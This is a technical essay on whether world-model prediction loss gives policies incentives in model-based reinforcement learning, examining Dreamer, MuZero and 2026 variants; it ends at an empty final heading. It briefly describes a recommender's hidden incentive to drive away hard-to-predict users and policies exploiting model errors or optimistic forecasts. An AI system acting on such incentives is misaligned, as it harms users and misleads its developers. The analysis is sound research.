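# Whether World-Model Prediction Loss Gives the Policy Incentives in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

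## Background: two objectives in one agent, and what counts as an incentive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, to increase the total reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a second network trained to predict what follows from an action. It may predict the next observation or a compressed description of the situation (a latent state), and it often predicts the reward as well. The agent can then try out actions in the model, which is faster than trying them on, for example, a real robot, and doesn't risk breaking it.

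The world model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the policy learns to increase reward. But the agent's actions also change what the model has to predict. For example, the model will make few errors if the agent never leaves an empty room. This raises the question of whether training the world model is enough to make the agent favour a world it can predict, or perhaps one it cannot. The answer depends on where the prediction error enters the calculation that updates the policy, and tracking this requires some notation.

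### The learning loop

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic algorithm as a loop. The agent acts in the environment and adds the resulting experience to a dataset. It updates the world model on that dataset, uses the model to update the policy, and then acts again.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes two main ways the model can help the agent. The agent can plan as it acts, running candidate action sequences through the model, executing the first step of the best one, and planning again after the next observation. Or it can use the model as a simulator and train a policy network on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and rewards generated by the model instead of the environment. The Dreamer family of agents takes the second approach.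 The word "policy" covers both the trained network and the search.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) taught an agent to drive a simulated race car from pixels, an early and unusually clean case of optimising the two objectives separately. They first recorded the images and actions from 10,000 drives by a random policy. On these recordings, without any reward signal, they trained a world model consisting of a compressor, which turns each frame into 32 numbers, and a predictor, which gives a probability distribution over the next compressed frame. Together the two have about 4.8 million parameters. The controller has 867, which an evolutionary search tuned to maximise the score on the track. That score did not include prediction error.

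### The prediction loss, and why the policy appears in it

Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the world model and $\theta$ for those of the policy. The prediction loss is

$$L(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d_\theta}\big[-\ln p_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ what came next, and $p_\phi(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability the model gave to that outcome in advance. The higher this probability, the smaller the loss. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this loss with the sign reversed, maximising the log-likelihood. The loss depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$ through $d_\theta$, the distribution of situations and actions the agent meets when it acts according to $\theta$. If a household robot never goes into the garage, its errors about the garage do not affect $L$.

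The role of $\theta$ in the formula is easy to miss because the code that trains the model usually handles only a store of recordings and a network. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) makes it explicit by describing the procedure as a game between a policy player and a model player. The model's loss is computed over the states that the current policy visits, so each player's score depends on the parameters of both. Only real transitions count towards this loss, because a model has to learn the environment's dynamics from trajectories that the environment produced, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) points out. In the race-car experiment, a random policy made all the recordings, so the controller's parameters had no influence on $L$. In the usual loop, the policy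 being trained makes the recordings, so $\theta$ does affect $L$, though with some delay because the store also holds recordings from older versions of the policy.

The policy has its own objective,

$$J(\theta;\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the total reward to expect if the policy $\pi_\theta$ acts in the world as the model describes it. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The semicolon marks $\phi$ as something that policy training takes as given.

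Better prediction usually helps the policy, but not always. Lambert and colleagues, who named this problem objective mismatch, started with a trained model of the cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart). An agent using this model earned a reward of 176. The researchers then searched for changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without worsening its predictions on held-out data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. So $L$ and $J$ are separate scores, and one is a poor guide to the other.

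### Decoupled training and the stop-gradient

Two scores and two sets of parameters give four derivatives, each of which measures how one score changes when training slightly changes one set of parameters.

| Derivative | What following it would do | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|
| of $L$ in $\phi$ | bring predictions closer to recorded experience | uses it |
| of $J$ in $\theta$ | make actions with high predicted reward more likely | uses it |
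| of $L$ in $\theta$ | steer the agent towards situations that the model predicts well | ignores it |
| of $J$ in $\phi$ | make the model predict more reward for whatever the policy does | ignores it |

Decoupled training alternates, or runs in parallel, the two updates

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k;\phi_k),\qquad \phi_{k+1}=\phi_k-\beta\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi_k,\theta_k),$$

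where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Each part improves its own score and treats the other as fixed. This is the simplest algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues consider. They found it slow, and prefer versions in which one player adapts much faster than the other, but their versions divide up the scores in the same way. The idea is older still: Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, has the agent freeze the model's weights while the controller learns, and then unfreeze them and retrain the model in a "sleep phase".

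There is nothing exotic about the derivative of $L$ in $\theta$. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey the ways of differentiating an average when the parameters sit in the distribution over which one averages, and the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning is one of their cases. Put prediction error where the reward normally stands, and the same formula gives

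$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

with $\tau$ a recorded episode and $\ell_\phi(\tau)$ the model's error on it. A policy that stepped against this derivative would drift away from episodes that the model predicts badly. Anyone who can train a policy on reward could train it on this quantity as well. Decoupled training just never does.

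Ignoring the derivative of $J$ in $\phi$ also matters because a model that followed it would learn to predict high reward. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about robot systems in which a single network predicts and acts. It says that joint optimisation may encourage such a network to generate overly optimistic states, which its policy then exploits at the expense of real-world performance. The paper discusses separate training as a remedy, but adds that controlling the model's bias and coordinating the two parts remain hard.

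Programmers keep derivatives apart with an instruction called a stop-gradient. It lets a value take part in a calculation but blocks any training signal from flowing back through it. In the notation of Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*,

$$\mathrm{SG}\{f_\theta\}=f_\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{SG}\{f_\theta\}=0.$$

The documentation of JAX, a software library for this kind of computation, gives a simple example. The derivative of $x^2$ at $x=3$ is 6. Wrapping $x$ in a stop-gradient makes the derivative 0 but leaves the square at 9.

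A stop-gradient blocks differentiation along a path inside a calculation. None is needed on the path from $\theta$ to $L$ through the recorded data, because the agent's actions and the environment's responses are stored as plain numbers, with no record of the parameters that led to them. The software therefore has nothing to differentiate there, and anyone who wanted that derivative would have to add it deliberately, with an estimator like the one above.

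Shen and colleagues also warn that updates which leave out some of the terms may not be the gradient of any objective, and could in principle cycle. The two updates in decoupled training, taken together, are not guaranteed to be the gradient of a single objective either. There may therefore be nothing that the agent as a whole optimises, so it is safer to ask what changes $\theta$.

### Two rooms

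In a simple example, an agent chooses between two rooms once per episode. With probability $q$, its policy chooses a quiet room, where the next observation is certain (for example, a lamp that is always on). Otherwise it chooses a noisy room, where the next observation is the result of a fair coin toss. The reward is 1.0 in the quiet room and 1.2 in the noisy room. The policy makes no other choices, so $\theta$ is just $q$.

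The best possible model gives the lamp probability 1 and has a loss of $-\ln 1=0$ in the quiet room. In the noisy room it can do no better than give each side of the coin one half, for a loss of $\ln 2=0.693$ nats (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). So

$$L=0.693\,(1-q),\qquad J=1.0\,q+1.2\,(1-q)=1.2-0.2\,q.$$

Raising $q$ by 0.1 would lower the prediction loss by 0.069 and the reward by 0.02. Decoupled training changes $q$ based only on the reward, so it pushes $q$ down to 0. The agent then always ends up in the noisy room, where the reward is 1.2 and further model training cannot reduce the prediction loss below 0.693, compared with a loss of zero in the quiet room.

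These numbers depend on the log-loss. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead score their model player by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures only how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, so a perfect model scores 0 in both rooms. Log-loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the environment, the randomness that no model can remove. If a partly trained model gives heads a probability of 0.9, its log-loss in the noisy room is 1.204 nats, of which 0.511 comes from its own error and 0.693 from the coin. The choice of measure makes no difference when fitting $\phi$, because the model cannot change the coin's contribution. A policy that responded to $L$ could remove that contribution as well by walking into the other room.

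### Present, revealed, pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three things we might mean by saying that this agent has an incentive to enter the quiet room. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

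Their example is a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the harder ones. This incentive is hidden from a learning algorithm that does not account for how its recommendations change the audience. An algorithm to which the incentive is revealed may still fail to pursue it, for example because it is too hard to learn which recommendations drive users away.

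Because the agent has two scores, any claim about an incentive must specify which score it refers to. In the two-room case, there is an incentive to enter the quiet room under $L$ but not under $J$, because entering lowers $J$ by 0.2. With decoupled training, the agent does not pursue the incentive under $L$, because $L$ never changes $q$.

If we swap the rewards so that the quiet room gives 1.2, the same training sends the agent there for the reward. The prediction loss drops to zero, although the incentives from prediction have not changed. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing or hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. An agent that settles in a predictable place is therefore weak evidence that prediction loss gives it an incentive to do so. A better test holds the rewards fixed, changes only how predictable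 a room is, and checks whether $q$ changes. This test isolates the incentive from prediction only because nothing follows the choice of room. In a longer task, predictability can help the agent earn reward, as steady traffic helps a driver catch a train, and a policy that learns from reward alone will then learn to seek it.

### Value-neutral prediction

A prediction loss can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without giving the agent any incentive of this kind. The loss is *value-neutral* if it does not change which outcomes training teaches the policy to prefer, even if it changes the information the policy can use.

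Suppose the world model also predicts reward, and early in training it wrongly predicts 0.9 for the noisy room, so the policy favours the quiet one. A few exploratory visits supply the missing data, prediction training corrects the figure to 1.2, and the policy switches to the noisy room. The prediction loss has changed the policy's action by correcting a reward estimate, but the policy still ranks outcomes by reward. Prediction training likewise made Ha and Schmidhuber's race-car agent drive much better without changing how its driving was scored. The agent averaged 632 when its controller received only the compressed current frame, and 906 when the controller also received the predictor's internal state. A score of 900 counts as solving the task.

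By contrast, a policy could have the objective $J-\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss. In the two rooms, the slope of this objective in $q$ is $-0.2+0.693\,\lambda$, which is positive once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.29. Above that weight, the agent enters the quiet room even though its model is perfect and correctly predicts more reward in the other room. The prediction loss in this objective is therefore not value-neutral, because it changes the agent's choice in a way that no further learning would reverse.

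The boundary is less clear when the reward is learned, because prediction training then also produces the numbers the policy uses to rank outcomes. As long as the training target is the reward the environment actually gave, it seems right to count errors in those numbers as factual errors. But only data can correct them, and a policy that always avoids the noisy room will not collect that data.

In a real agent, $L$ could still reach the policy in several ways. Its gradients may shape the latent state that the policy reads, and in some designs prediction and action share a network. A planner's objective may include a prediction-error term. The policy also affects which data the model learns from, and where the model stays wrong, the policy may pursue reward that the model predicts but the environment does not give, which is known as model exploitation. Designers sometimes compute a reward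 from the model's own error or uncertainty; Latyshev and Panov review such methods. Others train the model and policy on a common objective, as do two of the four families of remedies for objective mismatch in the survey by Wei and colleagues. When developers train many agents and keep the best, their selection can favour policies that make prediction easy even if no gradient does, as Krueger and colleagues demonstrated in small experiments.

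## Dreamer: where the gradients run and where they stop

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and his collaborators have developed since 2019, mainly at Google and the University of Toronto. Each agent learns a world model from recorded experience and trains its policy, a network called the actor, on imagined rollouts. The actor's input is latent states rather than images, and the content of those states depends on prediction training. If prediction loss changes behaviour through the latent state, the effect should therefore be clear in Dreamer.

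### The world model's three losses

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced the third version, DreamerV3, and ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. A training step starts with 16 recorded sequences of 64 time steps each. The world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which describes each moment in two parts:

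$$h_t=f_\phi(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t\mid h_t).$$

The sequence model $f_\phi$ maintains a memory $h_t$ of the past, including the last action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder $q_\phi$ uses the current image $x_t$ to produce a set of discrete codes $z_t$, and the dynamics predictor $p_\phi$ estimates those codes from the memory alone. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state $s_t$. Other networks use $s_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. Imagined rollouts have no images, so they use the estimates $\hat z_t$ instead of $z_t$.

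Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}&=-\ln p_\phi(x_t\mid s_t)-\ln p_\phi(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p_\phi(c_t\mid s_t),\\
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{SG}\{q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\}\,\|\,p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big),\\
\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{SG}\{p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)\}\,]\big).
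\end{aligned}$$

KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between the encoder's probabilities and the predictor's. When the encoder is certain of its codes, the divergence equals $-\ln p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)$, which is the prediction loss $L$ of the previous section with the latent codes in place of the next observation.

The dynamics loss and the representation loss always have the same value, but the stop-gradient sits in a different place in each, so they change different weights. The dynamics loss holds the codes fixed and moves the predictor towards them. The representation loss, whose coefficient is a tenth as large, moves the codes towards a fixed prediction. Both losses have a floor of 1 nat, so they provide no gradient once the divergence falls below that. Hafner and colleagues added the floor because the model could otherwise make its codes trivially easy to predict by leaving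 out most of what the image shows.

The stop-gradients separate the two losses only within a time step. The memory $h_t$ depends on earlier codes, so the dynamics loss also reaches the encoder's output at earlier steps. The memory also depends on $a_{t-1}$, which the actor chose. The gradient reaches that action but does not continue into the actor, because the recording holds the action as a plain number.

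### Descriptions that are easier to predict

The representation loss is the part of Dreamer that most resembles a preference for predictability, because it makes latent states easier to predict. But it can only change how the encoder summarises images the agent has already received.

In the earlier noisy-room example, a code that records the coin's face adds 0.693 nats of divergence, ignoring the 1% of uniform probability that Dreamer mixes into both distributions. If nothing else in the room is unpredictable, the divergence is below the floor and the encoder has no incentive to drop the coin. With two coins visible, the divergence is 1.386. Dropping one would bring the loss down to the floor, a reduction of 0.039 at weight 0.1. But this would increase the loss of a decoder that had to give probabilities for the missing face by 0.693, so the encoder should keep both.

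Dreamer's image reconstruction loss is a squared error over pixels, though, so the penalty for dropping a detail depends on how many pixels it fills. DreamerV2 did worse than its competitors on the Atari game Video Pinball. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, suspect that the reconstruction loss is the cause, because the ball, the most important object in the game, takes up a single pixel.

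Leaving a detail out of the latent state can change what the agent does. Suppose the noisy room gives a reward of 1.2 for correctly naming the face of a visible coin and nothing for a wrong answer, while the quiet room gives 1.0. An actor whose latent state includes the coin gets 1.2 in the noisy room. Without the coin, it has to guess and averages 0.6, so it does better in the quiet room. Prediction training would then have sent the agent to the more predictable room. The loss is still value-neutral in the sense defined earlier, because restoring the coin to the latent state would send the agent back. But the representation loss discourages encoding unpredictable details, so tasks that depend on them are the most likely to suffer. The reward term counteracts this. It has ten times the weight of the representation loss, and it favours latent states that include the coin because the model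 cannot predict the reward without it.

### What the critic and the actor learn from

After the world-model losses come the critic and the actor. Starting from the latent states of the recorded sequences, the actor and the world model generate imagined rollouts of 15 steps. For each imagined state the agent computes a return,

$$R_t^\lambda=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big),$$

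with $\gamma=0.997$ and $\lambda=0.95$. Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the model's predictions and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. At the last step the critic's estimate stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The critic learns to predict these returns by minimising $-\sum_t\ln p_\psi(R_t^\lambda\mid s_t)$, where $\psi$ stands for its own parameters.

The actor minimises

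$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{SG}\Big\{\frac{R_t^\lambda-v_\psi(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\Big\}\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\mathrm H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)]\Big].$$

The fraction is positive when an imagined action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and the loss then makes that action more likely. $S$ is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, which keeps the signal on a similar scale across tasks. The last term, with $\eta=0.0003$, rewards randomness in the actor's choices so that it keeps exploring. This is the only part of the loss besides predicted return, and it depends on how random the actor's choices are, not on how predictable their results are.

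The first part has the same form as the formula for $\nabla_\theta L$ in the previous section, with predicted return in place of the model's error. The model's error or uncertainty would appear there only if a designer added it to the reward, as in some exploration bonuses.

### A gradient through the model and a gradient of its loss

Some versions of Dreamer train the actor by differentiating through the world model, which can sound like the leak this topic is about. A gradient passes from the end of an imagined rollout, back through the model's layers, and into the actor's weights. What matters is the quantity at the end of the rollout. For a single step, the chain rule gives

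$$\frac{\partial \hat r_{t+1}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \hat r_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\;\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\;\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

The middle factor comes from the world model and measures how the predicted next state changes with the action. For example, a robot's reward might be the distance in centimetres that it slides a block. If the model predicts that the block will slide half a centimetre further for each extra unit of force, the first two factors multiply to 0.5 and the actor learns to push harder. The product doesn't include the model's past prediction error on hard pushes. If the 0.5 is wrong, the actor will learn the wrong thing, but that is model exploitation, a separate way the model can affect the policy.

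The prediction loss, which trains the world model, compares the predicted slide with the measured one. An imagined rollout contains no measurements, so the loss can be computed only on recordings, and no gradient flows from those back to the actor.

In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the first Dreamer's actor entirely by differentiating through the world model. Their algorithm updates the model on recorded data, then holds it fixed while the gradient of predicted value passes through it to the actor. These gradients carried useful information about reward, since the agent averaged 823 points over 20 control tasks after 5 million environment steps, against 786 for the best agent without a world model after 100 million.

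DreamerV2 combined this method with Reinforce, which, like the actor loss above, uses the return of each sampled rollout and requires no derivative of the model. A parameter $\rho$ sets the mix. Hafner and colleagues found that Reinforce alone ($\rho=1$) worked much better on Atari, while differentiation through the model alone ($\rho=0$) worked much better for continuous control. In an Atari experiment, an agent that used only gradients through the model did worse on 44 of 55 games than one that used the mixture. The DreamerV3 paper specifies Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions, so in DreamerV3 no gradient passes through the model to the actor.

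Later implementations differ in whether they send policy gradients back through the world model. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) write in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* that their DreamerV3 variant does so for continuous actions. PyTorch's guide to its version of the agent, *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, lists both methods as options. The choice affects how noisy or biased the training signal is. In either case the actor maximises predicted return, and no version of Dreamer trains it on how its choices would change the model's prediction error.

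### What flows back into the world model

The task also influences the world model. In DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues kept this influence to a minimum by holding the world model fixed during behaviour learning, so that neither the actor's gradients nor the critic's could alter the latent states. Information about the task entered those states only through the reward predictor.

DreamerV3 adds a second source by training the critic on recorded sequences as well as imagined ones, with a weight of 0.3, to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. In the PyTorch code, the gradient of this extra loss flows into the RSSM if the world-model loss passes on its latent states without detaching them. But the imagined rollouts start from detached copies of the latent states, which block any gradient back to the recordings. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar et al., 2026) also includes the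 value objective among the signals that train DreamerV3's encoder.

| Loss in DreamerV3 | Weight | Networks it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Image, reward and continuation prediction | 1 | encoder, sequence model and the predictors themselves |
| Dynamics | 1 | dynamics predictor, sequence model, encoder at earlier steps |
| Representation | 0.1 | encoder, sequence model |
| Critic on imagined rollouts | 1 | critic |
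| Critic on recorded sequences | 0.3 | critic, encoder, sequence model |
| Actor | 1 | actor |

DreamerV3 is therefore not strictly decoupled, because its world model learns from the critic's loss as well as its own prediction loss. The critic's loss is still a prediction loss, and it favours latent states from which the critic can estimate the return accurately, whether that return is high or low. It doesn't push the model to forecast higher returns, which would be the dangerous kind of gradient.

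The PyTorch version also passes all of these losses to one optimiser, which updates the three components together. Even when the losses are added, each weight's gradient comes only from the losses that have a gradient path to it. For the actor's weights, that is only the loss in the last row of the table.

### Blocking the image gradients

Hafner and colleagues tested how much DreamerV2's actor depends on what prediction training puts into the latent state by inserting a stop-gradient between that state and one of the predictors that read it. With the image gradients blocked, the decoder still learns to reconstruct images as well as it can, but its errors no longer shape the latent state. They ran the agent on 55 Atari games and scored it by the clipped record mean, which divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1, and averages over the games.

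| Agent | Clipped record mean | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 0.25 | |
| Reward gradients blocked | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients blocked | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Without image gradients, the agent learned almost nothing. Blocking the reward gradients made little difference by this measure. The median rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.68. Another average, uncapped and normalised by a professional player's scores, fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but Hafner and colleagues warn that it is dominated by a few games on which the player did badly. They suggest that representations not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which would explain the 15 games that improved.

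The DreamerV3 paper repeated the comparison on 14 tasks from a wider range of domains. This time, one variant blocked both the reward and value gradients, and the other blocked the reconstruction gradients. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. Most earlier agents, including MuZero, rely on reward and value prediction instead.

These large effects on behaviour are evidence that the prediction loss gives the policy information, not that it gives the policy an incentive. Blocking the image gradients left the actor's objective unchanged but removed most of what the actor could know about the screen. A preference for predictable outcomes would tend to lower scores, so removing its source should have raised them, but they collapsed. The loss of information was so large that it could have masked the effect of a weak preference. A better reason to doubt that the actor has such a preference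 is that its loss has no term that would train one. The test proposed earlier, which varies only how predictable an outcome is, would be more direct.

### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the world model and the policy in separate stages. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It never acts in the game during training, so the policy cannot affect the prediction loss even by changing the data, as was also true of Ha and Schmidhuber's race-car agent.

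Training has three phases. The first trains a transformer to predict video from past frames and actions. The second continues this training and adds inputs called agent tokens, from which small output networks, or heads, predict the human players' actions and the rewards. The third freezes the transformer and uses reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to update only the policy head and a value head, which serves as the critic.

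The second phase departs from earlier Dreamers because prediction loss now changes weights that the policy uses to compute its actions. But that loss measures how well the transformer predicts fixed human recordings, so its gradient doesn't reflect how the policy's own choices would make the future easier or harder to predict. Hafner and colleagues also prevent the agent's task from directly altering the model's forecast. The agent tokens can draw on all the other inputs, but nothing else in the transformer can draw on them, so the task can affect the forecast only through the agent's actions.

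They also apply the video loss to only half of the training mixture, a uniform sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". The other half consists of sequences in which the player completed one of the tasks, so learning dynamics from it would overrepresent successes. Data selection can therefore inflate a model's forecasts, as a gradient can.

A footnote describes leaving the transformer unfrozen in the third phase. This brings small gains but takes more compute, and training must still include the dynamics and reward losses, along with the loss for the original imitation policy, to preserve those functions. That fits the previous section's concern about joint training, because once policy gradients can change the world model, something has to keep it consistent with the recordings.

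The third phase also penalises the policy for straying from a frozen copy of itself that imitates the human players. This probably keeps the agent in situations that resemble the recordings, where the model should predict best. The penalty compares action probabilities and would be the same if the model's error were zero, although its effect might look like an attraction to predictable places.

Over 1,000 hour-long games, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, which no agent had previously done from recordings alone. Before any reinforcement learning, an imitation policy built on the world model's features did better than one built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model trained on far more data. Neither policy was maximising reward, so the advantage had to come from the information in the features. This supports the same conclusion as the collapse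 in the Atari ablation.

### Variants from 2026

Several recent agents change the prediction loss but not the actor's objective. Morihira and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's image decoder with a loss that trains the latent state to match the encoder's summary of the same image and keeps its features from duplicating one another. The resulting agent, R2-Dreamer, was competitive with DreamerV3 on standard control and robot-arm tasks and trained 1.59 times as fast. It did substantially better on a new set of tasks with very small objects, the details that a squared error over pixels is most likely to lose. One of these is a reaching task whose target is a third of its usual size.

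Bredis and colleagues also dropped the decoder, but their model predicts the encoder's summary of the next image. It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four navigation tasks that require memory. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they switched the target back to the current image. They then trained a separate decoder on each model's frozen latent states to see what it had retained. In the images decoded from their model, objects stayed in place over time, while in those from the other two, objects tended to appear briefly and fade. The actor objective was the same, so changing the prediction target affected both what the actor could remember and how well it scored.

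*DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the separation for a quadrotor that has to fly through moving gates. A learned model predicts how the gates move, and a hand-written physics simulator predicts how the drone moves. The actor receives the latent state through a stop-gradient, while gradients of the rewards for smooth, accurate flight pass through the simulator. Errors in the learned model can still give the actor a wrong estimate of where a gate will be, but they can't distort the derivative of the drone's motion with respect to thrust.

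The separation changes in a subtler way in DreamFormer, a robot-arm agent by Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *DreamFormer*. They first train a world model without any rewards, on recordings of people operating the arm freely. They then train a policy in imagination to imitate expert demonstrations, with the reward

$$r_t=\frac{s_t^E\cdot s_t^\pi}{\max(\lVert s_t^E\rVert,\lVert s_t^\pi\rVert)^2},$$

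where $s_t^E$ is the expert's latent state and $s_t^\pi$ the policy's. The reward is 1 when the two coincide. It doesn't measure the model's error, so it gives the policy no direct reason to seek predictable situations. On a benchmark of five-task chains, DreamFormer completed 2.52 tasks on average, against 2.34 for the closest comparable agent.

But prediction training produced the latent space in which this reward measures similarity. If the latent state omits which way a cup's handle points, a rollout that leaves the handle facing backwards gets the same reward as one that copies the expert exactly. In DreamerV3, an omission like that can hide a reward from the actor, but the environment still gives the reward, and training the model to predict it can restore the missing detail to the latent state. DreamFormer's policy has no reward from outside the latent space to correct the omission.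 The prediction loss is therefore not fully value-neutral here, because it helps determine which outcomes get equal reward.

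## MuZero and other agents in which prediction and action share a network

Dreamer's actor has its own weights, and only the actor's loss changes them. MuZero, a game-playing agent from the AI company DeepMind, instead uses one network both to predict what will happen and to propose moves, and trains it on a single loss that adds up the errors of all its outputs. If prediction loss can affect an agent's actions through shared weights, it should do so in MuZero.

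### How MuZero chooses a move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero on AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches ahead using the rules of the game. MuZero doesn't get the rules, so it learns a model to search with. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for the average score on 57 Atari games. The network has three parts:

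$$s^0=h_w(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g_w(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f_w(s^k).$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, since the earlier split into $\phi$ for the model and $\theta$ for the policy no longer applies. The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns action probabilities $p^k$ and an estimate $v^k$ of future reward.

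MuZero predicts rewards, values and moves, but not observations. Its latent states only have to make those predictions accurate. They don't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so a driving agent built this way could ignore the clouds.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one position at a time. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every branch, follows the action with the highest value of

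$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations predicted for the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that the network initially gave the action, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c$ stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it. The search then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, and updates $Q$ for every action on that path. When the search ends, the agent picks a real move at random, favouring those with the most visits.

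So the search favors actions with high predicted value, starting with those to which the network assigns high probability. The formula contains no term for prediction error. Its second part shrinks as $N$ grows, but $N$ counts simulations in the current search, not real experience, so this part is not a bonus for uncertainty about the environment. $N$ starts at zero for an action that the agent has taken a million times, just as it does for one that the agent has never taken.

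### One loss for the model and the policy

For training, MuZero takes a position from its recordings, feeds the next five recorded actions through $g$, and compares the outputs with what happened:

$$\ell_t(w)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The reward target $u$ comes from the environment. The value target $z$ is the return from the agent's own play. In board games this is the final result, and in Atari it is ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that the agent's own search gave each move. The last term penalizes large weights.

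MuZero therefore has no separate policy objective like Dreamer's actor loss. The policy improves by learning to predict the result of a search, which usually finds a better move than the network proposes alone. The next search then starts from better proposals. By the end of training on Atari, the policy output played well even without a search.

The gradients aren't separated between model and policy either, so this agent is not decoupled in any useful sense. The gradient from an error in the value predicted five steps ahead passes back through $f$, through five applications of $g$, and into $h$. The layers in $g$ and $h$ also produce the latent states from which $f$ computes the move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues halve the gradient at the start of each dynamics step to keep its total size steady, but they don't block it.

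### Whether the value loss favours predictable returns

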